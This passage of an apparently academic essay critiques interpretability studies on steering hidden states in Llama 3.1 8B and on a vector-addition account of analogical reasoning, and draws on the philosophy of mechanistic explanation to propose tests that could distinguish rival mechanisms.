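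Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have approximately the same geometry. However, their method makes high correlations likely, especially for letters and ages, where the researchers supplied the order of the points. For example, four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have no inherent order, and every pair is 1.41 apart in a straight line. But along a path that visits them in turn, the second is 1.41 from the first, the third is 2.83 and the fourth is 4.24. The path distances for any other set of evenly spaced points visited in the same order would correlate perfectly with these, even if the two sets had nothing else in common. Drawing both curves through the ages in a scrambled order would show how much of the 0.999 correlation comes from the method. This is less of a problem for days and months, because the researchers read the order from the hidden states.

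### Steering in both directions

The interventions are more informative. To steer the model from Tuesday to Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced its hidden state with each of 50 points along a path between the average states for the two days, and let the model continue from there. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes words unrelated to the week became more likely than any single day.

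A perfect circle of radius 1, with the seven days evenly spaced around it, shows why this might happen. Tuesday and Friday are three sevenths of a turn apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre and almost equally far from all seven days. The model rarely if ever produces such states by itself.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers added up their distance from the behaviour manifold along each path. The totals for straight lines were on average 2.8 times as large:

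| Task | Steering along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This is causal evidence that the position of the state affects the answer, but two features of the comparison favour the curve. First, the curve passes exactly through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday, so the answers will come in order as long as inserting each average state produces the matching day. A zigzag of straight lines through the same states would also do this, and would be a better baseline because it differs from the smooth curve only between those states. Second, steering along the curve changes only the 64 dimensions and keeps the rest of the prompt's own state, while the straight-line method replaces the whole state. Some of the gap between the methods may come from this difference rather than the shape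 of the path.

The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and using optimisation to find hidden states that would produce it. The search began from a straight line and did not use the activation curve, but the states it found still bent towards that curve. On a measure where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, they scored 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for straight lines. For ages the score was only 0.47, against 0.24. This seems the strongest result in the study, because the search could have found states elsewhere. But the measure ignores movement in directions that the curve doesn't use, so the true agreement may be lower.

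### Steering on a grid

The same method works on surfaces. Following Park and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model random walks of 2,048 words on two hidden graphs, a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder. Distances along the fitted surfaces correlated at 0.99 for both graphs, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for straight-line distances. When the researchers moved the state along one coordinate of the surface, the predicted position moved smoothly along one axis of the grid and stayed almost still along the other.

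Lepori and colleagues had studied similar grids without intervening on the geometry. Intervening on it shows that the model's next word depends on where the state lies on the surface, but not that the model used the surface to compute which words are valid neighbours. The heads that copy earlier words may already have gathered those neighbours by the time the state reaches layer 28, in which case moving the state would just replace one set of neighbours with another.

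A final experiment used a small network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. The correlation was 0.99 along the curves and 0.06 along straight lines, but the researchers calculated the "behaviour" as a set of probabilities from distances between the network's hidden states, so a close match is not surprising. The images are better evidence, because steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

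### How close is layer 28 to the answer?

Wurgaft and colleagues say they chose a late layer, layer 28 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so that the model would have finished computing the geometry. That is sensible for controlling the output, but it limits what the experiment can reveal about how the model computes that geometry.

By this stage, the state may be little more than the answer in another form. Suppose the state is a point on a circle, each day has a direction on the same circle in the unembedding matrix, and the score for a day is 5 times the cosine of the angle between them. A state at Friday then gives Friday a probability of 76% and Thursday and Saturday 12% each. The probabilities shift towards other days as the state moves round the circle. The curve of states therefore matches the curve of probabilities, and steering along the first moves the output along the second, simply because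 the output layer turns nearby directions into similar scores. This would happen however the model added four to Monday.

If the logit lens at layer 28 already gives nearly the same probabilities as the final output, the steering results concern the last step of the computation. This is quite likely for simple questions, since Merullo and colleagues saw the answer become the leading prediction at layer 19 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium. Steering at earlier layers would then be a better test, especially at an input's position. Rotating the state at "Monday" two sevenths of a turn, to where "Wednesday" lies, should change the answer to "four days after Monday" from Friday to Sunday. If the rotation also shifted the answer correctly for other increments, the circle would be part of the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments act directly on the output and that steering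 the intermediate quantities remains to be done.

### A test for the additive account of analogy

Minegishi and colleagues left direct edits to the geometry of their small transformer to future work. As further geometric evidence, they trained a probe that predicts whether a given relation holds between two entities, using the score $e_i^\top W e_j$, where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the entities' embeddings. The probe was 81.1% accurate. Over training, the functor token's vector $f$ interacted less and less with the probe's matrix $W$. If it did not interact at all, adding $f$ to both entities would leave the score unchanged, which is what should happen in a step that carries a whole system of relations to another category. Because this evidence comes from a probe, it doesn't show that the model takes that step.

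The additive account makes more specific predictions than these measurements test. Suppose the input is the entity C followed by f, and the right answer is C′. Let $u_x$ be the unembedding vector for a possible answer $x$. If the model just adds the two embeddings, the score of $x$ is

$$u_x \cdot (e_C + f) = u_x \cdot e_C + u_x \cdot f.$$

The source entity and $f$ contribute separately to the score of C′, so removing $f$ should lower that score by the same amount whatever the source is. For example, if C′ scores 9 when the source is C and 6 when the source is B, and $f$ contributes 5 to each score, then the scores without $f$ should be 4 and 1.

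The main rival explanation is that f switches on a lookup, in which the feed-forward block detects the source and retrieves its counterpart. In that case, f should mostly raise the score of the right answer. For example, removing f might lower the score of C′ from 9 to 4 when the source is C, but leave it at 6 when the source is B. The attention weights should stay at their original values during these tests, because otherwise changing f would also change how much of the source the model copies.

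Other edits test the geometry itself. For simplicity, suppose the model chooses the answer nearest to $e_C + f$, with B at $(0, 0)$, C at $(1, 0)$, B′ at $(0, 3)$ and C′ at $(1, 3)$. The shared offset is $(0, 3)$. Subtracting it from the state leaves $(1, 0)$, so the model should answer C, which has the right role but the wrong category. C′ is still slightly closer than B′. If we instead move C 60% of the way towards B, the sum becomes $(0.4, 3)$ and the answer should change to B′.

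| Edit | If the model adds a vector | If f switches on a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Replace $f$ with the average offset of the training pairs | Held-out analogies stay correct | They fail, unless the offset also triggers the lookup |
| Subtract the average offset | The source's own category takes over, but C′ still beats B′ | C′ loses its lead over B′ |
| Move C gradually towards B | Scores change in proportion to the move | Scores change little, then jump |
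| Add a random vector of the same length | Little change | Little change |

In a variant of the additive account that lies between the two, the attention head transforms the source by a matrix $M$ before adding it. Moving C by $\delta$ should then change the score of $x$ by $u_x \cdot M\delta$ instead of $u_x \cdot \delta$. The researcher can read $M$ from the head's weights, so the two versions give different numerical predictions.

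Some edits that sound natural would not separate the accounts. In the version of the task with several functor tokens, replacing the whole vector of one with that of another has the same effect as typing the other token, so every account predicts that the answer will change category. A better swap uses the average offset to the other category, calculated only from training pairs. Moving the counterpart C′ would not help either. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, as the measurements of parallelism suggest, the embedding of C′ is not used to answer this question because C′ is not in the input, and changing its unembedding vector would alter its score under any account. Separate matrices would also mean that the falling energy Minegishi and colleagues measured between embeddings involves vectors that do not directly produce the answer. Only edits to the source and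 to f can separate the accounts.

The random vectors serve as a control, because a large enough change to a small network will disrupt almost any behaviour. In 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction, so a random edit should change a score only about a tenth as much as an edit of the same size along the direction that most affects that score. The researcher should calculate the offset from the embeddings rather than learn it with DAS, which could find a vector that works through a different mechanism. The test also needs many more held-out pairs than the default task provides, either from larger categories or from many separately trained models.

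A similar experiment could be run on the prompt that Minegishi and colleagues gave to Gemma, where entity 3 corresponds to 7 and entity 2 to 4. Moving the state at the final "3" most of the way towards the state for "2" should change the answer from 7 to 4. The choice of layer also matters here, because if the logit lens already ranks 7 first at the edited layer, the edit would change an answer the model had already computed.

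## What must an explanation of analogical reasoning show to count as mechanistic?

If someone edited the functor token's vector and the small transformer responded as the additive account predicts, that would be good evidence that the model adds a vector, but it would not settle whether vector addition explains analogical reasoning. Minegishi and colleagues write that their work turns analogy into "a concrete, mechanistically grounded phenomenon". Philosophers of science have long debated what such a claim requires, mostly with examples from biology and neuroscience.

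### From describing a behaviour to explaining it

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers its representations and the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's example, a cash register adds prices because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items, which is an explanation at the computational level. The register could represent the prices as decimal or binary numbers at the algorithmic level, and use gears or electronics at the implementation level.

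At the computational level, the small transformer finds the entity with the same relations in the other category. At the algorithmic level, it adds the functor vector to the source. The weights of the attention head and the other components implement that algorithm. A description can be correct at one level without explaining the next, just as knowing that a cash register adds doesn't tell us how it adds.

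A model can make accurate predictions about a phenomenon without explaining it. Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that Ptolemy's models describe the paths of the planets but don't explain them. Similarly, a blueprint of a Tinkertoy machine that plays tic-tac-toe would not explain how people play it.

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. A complete description also connects each stage to the next. If a researcher draws a mechanism as A → B → C but can't say what activity one of the arrows stands for, the explanation has a gap there.

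Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) adds a test, called mutual manipulability, of whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part's activity should change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Neuroscientists test the first direction by damaging or stimulating a brain region, and the second by recording from the region while a person performs a task. In a neural network, researchers can test the first by ablation or steering, and the second by comparing a part's activity on prompts that require the behaviour with its activity on similar prompts that don't.

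Craver also separates how-possibly models, which describe parts that could produce a behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the parts that do. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, notes that one can't tell which kind a model is from the model alone. A computer simulation of vision may reproduce some human visual abilities even if the brain performs none of the program's operations.

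Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a behaviour, rather than only redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables should stand for parts of the mechanism or their properties, and the dependencies between variables should stand for causal relations between those parts.

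Other philosophers reject this requirement. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) argues that some explanations in neuroscience are computational and not mechanistic. One such explanation concerns normalization, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Many brain areas seem to do this, possibly through different biological mechanisms, and the benefits of the computation may explain why it is so common. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) defends an explanation that works by leaving out details that make no difference to the behaviour being explained.

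Both views can be right because they suit different questions. Korchinski and colleagues explained parallelograms in word vectors by showing that independent attributes have additive effects on the logarithms of co-occurrence rates. That explanation applies to any method that preserves those statistics, so a map of one network's parts would add little. But the claim about the small transformer concerns particular parts, including an attention head that copies the source and a residual connection that adds it to the functor vector. Whether those parts work as claimed is a question about mechanism on either view.

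Mechanists generally don't offer necessary and sufficient conditions for something to be a mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes. Their accounts do suggest six practical tests:

- **Phenomenon:** What exactly does the system do, and when does it fail?
- **Parts:** Which components of the system does the explanation name?
- **Organisation:** How does each step lead to the next?
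- **Interventions:** Does changing the parts change the behaviour, and does changing the task change the activity of the parts?
- **Rivals:** Which other mechanisms would produce the same evidence?
- **Scope:** Which systems and inputs does the explanation cover?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed similar standards for explanations of neural networks in 2025. They say an explanation should concern a particular model, refer to real entities inside it, trace causes, and be falsifiable.

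### What behaviour needs explaining?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is misleading to treat behavioural studies as inferior to studies of a model's internals, because the search for a mechanism starts from a carefully described behaviour, and the ways that behaviour breaks down are clues to what produces it. For analogy, researchers have disagreed about the behaviour itself.

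In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most of a set of analogy problems that included number patterns, letter strings, verbal analogies and short stories. Lewis and Mitchell then changed the letter strings so that familiarity with the alphabet would help less. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" should become "i j l". But in a made-up alphabet where "m" follows "k", the answer is "i j m". On simple problems with made-up alphabets, people still did well, while the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell later found that the GPT models' answers to the story problems also depended on the order of the options.

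Webb and colleagues replied that the made-up alphabets also tested a separate skill, counting positions in an unfamiliar list. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people.

These results are about older models, but the dispute still shows why the phenomenon needs a definition. Choosing the wrong next letter is a failure of analogy if the ability is defined as getting the whole problem right, but not if it is defined as recognising that the last letter moves one step forward. When a model solves the problem by running code, an explanation of its success has to include the program.

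More recent studies have found closer matches between models and people. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, people rated most models' completions of four-term analogies above those written by other people. In *LLMs as models for analogical reasoning* (2025), Musker and colleagues used problems that link word meanings to patterns of letters and symbols. The best models matched people in several conditions but responded differently to some distractors. Musker and colleagues concluded that language models might provide a how-possibly explanation of human analogy, but probably not a how-actually one.

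The small transformer's task avoids much of this uncertainty, because the researchers know exactly what the training data contained. It also shares the central idea of structure-mapping, since the correct match depends on relations and not on resemblance. As a description of a behaviour, this passes the test. As a description of analogical reasoning, it leaves out a good deal:

| What analogy can involve | The default task |
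|---|---|
| Choosing a useful source | There is only one other category |
| Preferring relations that form a connected system | Every relation counts equally |
| Handling partial matches | The relations match exactly |
| Inferring something new about the target | The model only names a counterpart |

Choosing a source is often the hard part for people. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak in the early 1980s, many people had just read a story that could help them solve a problem but didn't use it until they received a hint. People also have to judge which relations to keep when a match is only partial. Someone who compares the atom with the solar system has to keep the attraction to the centre but drop the attraction between planets, because electrons repel one another. Minegishi and colleagues tested imperfect matches by randomising some labels, but the model still had to give the original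 counterpart and did not have to decide which relations to keep.

The last row of the table suggests an experiment in which training includes the fact (B, r40, C) but leaves out its match (B′, r40, C′) and every compositional fact that would reveal it. If the model could still complete (B′, r40, ?), it would be using the correspondence to learn something about the second category, which is what makes analogies useful. A model that names counterparts correctly may still be unable to do this.

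### Are the parts neurons or directions?

The main parts of the additive account are the vectors for the source and the functor token. Researchers disagree about whether vectors like these or individual neurons are the best units for explaining a network. In 2023, Anthropic researchers argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to other units, such as features learned by sparse autoencoders.

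In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata suggests that many jobs that look unrelated have a common history. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against reading much into the exact number.

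A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether researchers could predict what neurons do in another Qwen model. A judge model given only a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the tested layers raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

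In reply, the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it had to keep about twenty times as many. An explanation of a single answer could therefore be very long even if each neuron in it were easy to describe.

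Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers identify a neuron's function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For a mechanistic explanation, a neuron's output is the better guide to its function, because Machamer and colleagues define a part's function by what it contributes to the mechanism.

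Neurons and directions may both be useful units of explanation. Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have one true decomposition, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms for different purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in the feed-forward layers provide as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. But individual coordinates in the residual stream have no meaning on their own, so vectors are more sensible units there.

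The additive account describes vectors in the small transformer's residual stream but omits the 512 hidden neurons in its feed-forward block, which are few enough to examine one by one. If a neuron activated only when f followed the source C, and then raised only the score of C′, that would be evidence of a lookup. Neurons that had the same helpful effect across many pairs would fit a general transformation better.

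It is also unclear what the functor vector represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the model, from its content, what it represents. Here the vehicle is the embedding of f. Calling it a functor doesn't establish whether its content is "find the counterpart" or just "answer with something from the second category".

### Do the steps connect?

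In the proposed mechanism, attention and the residual connection add the vector for f to the source's vector, and the unembedding then scores each possible answer. The equation $e_t \approx e_s + f$ means the sum is close to the right answer's vector, but this doesn't guarantee that the right answer scores highest. The score is a dot product, which also depends on the length of each answer's vector.

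Suppose the first category contains B at $(0,0)$, C at $(1,0)$ and D at $(2,0)$, and let $f = (0,3)$. The unembedding vectors of the counterparts are exactly where the additive account puts them, with B′ at $(0,3)$, C′ at $(1,3)$ and D′ at $(2,3)$. For the source C, the sum is $(1,3)$, which is identical to the vector for C′. But the scores are

$$u_{B'} \cdot (1,3) = 9, \qquad u_{C'} \cdot (1,3) = 10, \qquad u_{D'} \cdot (1,3) = 11,$$

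so the model answers D′. The parallelogram is perfect and the answer is wrong.

The relationship between distance and score shows what is missing. For a state $x$ and an answer vector $u$,

$$\lVert x - u \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot u.$$

If the answers' unembedding vectors all have the same length, the closest answer also has the highest score. If they don't, something else, which could be the feed-forward block, has to correct for the difference. A complete account would therefore report the vectors' lengths or show how the block corrects for them.

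The order in which things change during training, including the fall in energy, may help to explain how the model acquired its mechanism. A separate explanation of how the trained model answers a question has to run from the input tokens to the scores.

### Do interventions work in both directions?

The edits to the source and functor vectors proposed earlier would test whether changing the parts changes the behaviour.

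Mutual manipulability also requires evidence that changing the task changes how the parts behave. The rise in attention from f to the source doesn't provide this, because the model needs the source to complete every kind of fact. It also needs the first token, A, to complete (A, r17, ?). If attention from relation labels to the source rises in the same way, the rise from f reflects learning to use the first token and isn't specific to analogy.

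*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that evidence from one direction can be misleading. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and chose the 12 neurons in two layers that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons had similar effects on reworded and new questions.

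However, replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the model's preference. The activations typically had a size of 2.53 and varied by only 0.12 between questions. The model depended on this steady signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital. By Craver's test, these neurons don't belong to a mechanism that identifies the right city, though they may belong to one for answering two-option questions.

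The functor token raises the same problem, because its embedding is identical in every analogical question. Deleting it would probably ruin the model's answers under almost any account, since nothing else in the input indicates what kind of answer is needed. Replacing it with its value from another analogical question would change nothing, because the value is the same. Neither test shows how f contributes to finding the right counterpart. The information that varies between questions comes from the source, so a convincing test has to change both the source vector and f, and check that the answers match what their sum predicts.

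### Could another mechanism produce the same evidence?

Even perfect results on these tests may not identify a single mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks and found that explanations were not unique at any stage. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When the search started from an algorithm instead, several algorithms could match the network perfectly in interchange interventions, and one algorithm could match several subspaces.

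Yavuz looked for something similar in pretrained models, starting from a Goodfire demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After the researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the character that links the film to Scar. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could produce it.

Yavuz used similar two-step questions with three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with ones from a run in which the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that changed the preference had one to eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common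 were each enough to change it.

Simple addition could produce this result without two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons moves the preference by 1 unit and the effects add up. If the model initially prefers the right answer by 4.5 units, any five neurons can reverse its preference, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it prefers the right answer by 7.5 units, reversing the preference takes eight neurons, so two separate sets would need 16. In general, if all the effects are positive and add up, two such sets can exist only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the initial preference.

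The data fit this explanation fairly well. The effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4 but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. The subsets may therefore be interchangeable parts of one mechanism, just as any five of eight people might be enough to push a car.

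A more serious problem for the additive account is that different algorithms can fit the same evidence. In the example with B, C and D, the model could add $(0,3)$ to the source. It could also change the sign of the source's second coordinate and then add $(0,3)$, which is a reflection. Every source has 0 as its second coordinate, so the two procedures give the same result for every question in the task.

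Adding the vector and reflecting give different results when the input is B′ followed by f. Adding the vector to $(0,3)$ gives $(0,6)$, which is not close to any entity in the first category. The reflection takes B′ back to B, at $(0,0)$. The default task never includes this input, so the model's answers can't distinguish the two procedures. Researchers could test the trained model on it or check the attention head's matrices for the sign change.

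Some of the geometric evidence may have an even simpler explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistical methods found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making many comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

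In the small transformer, the energy may instead fall mostly because the model memorises pairs. The energy measure covers every pair of counterparts, and in the version with ten pairs, nine are in the training data. If all ten pairs start equally far apart, and training brings the nine memorised pairs together without moving the held-out pair, the energy still falls by 90%. Researchers should report the energy of held-out pairs separately. They could also train a model on two categories whose relations don't match, to see how much the energy falls when the model can only memorise the pairs.

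Williams and colleagues suggest looking for behavioural signatures of particular algorithms, and the model's mistakes could provide one. If the model adds a vector, its wrong answers should usually be the counterparts of entities whose embeddings lie close to the source. A lookup might not produce this pattern.

### How far does the explanation reach?

A mechanism that works in one network may not exist in another that performs the same task. Minegishi and colleagues found clearly aligned categories in the embeddings of their one-layer transformer but very little alignment in a four-layer one. They suggest that larger models can fit the training data without learning this alignment, and that this may be why deeper models did worse at analogies under the default settings.

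Deeper models could also solve the analogies with a better learning rate, so it would be useful to know whether their embeddings were aligned when they succeeded. If they were, the additive account would cover more than one architecture. If they weren't, aligned embeddings would not be necessary for the ability, although a deep model might align the categories in a later layer.

Minegishi and colleagues say they have not shown that language models use shared relational structure to learn more efficiently. But they claim in their introduction that the mechanism from the synthetic task is also present in pretrained language models. The additive account is only a how-possibly explanation of Gemma's answers, because addition could produce them but no experiment has shown that it does.

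An explanation can have a narrow scope even within a single model. The neuron groups that Yavuz selected for two-step questions worked on reworded versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions. So an explanation of how a model gets from France to Paris may not explain how it gets from *Persuasion* to Jane Austen, even if both answers complete an analogy.

Explaining how a network solves analogies is also different from explaining how people do. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) argues that some neural networks are good mechanistic models of the brain, provided the right kind of mapping connects the two. Nobody has established such a mapping for the functor token or the step that adds its vector. If the small transformer passed every test, researchers would know how it finds a counterpart, but they would still need separate evidence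 from people to know whether that finding is relevant to human reasoning.
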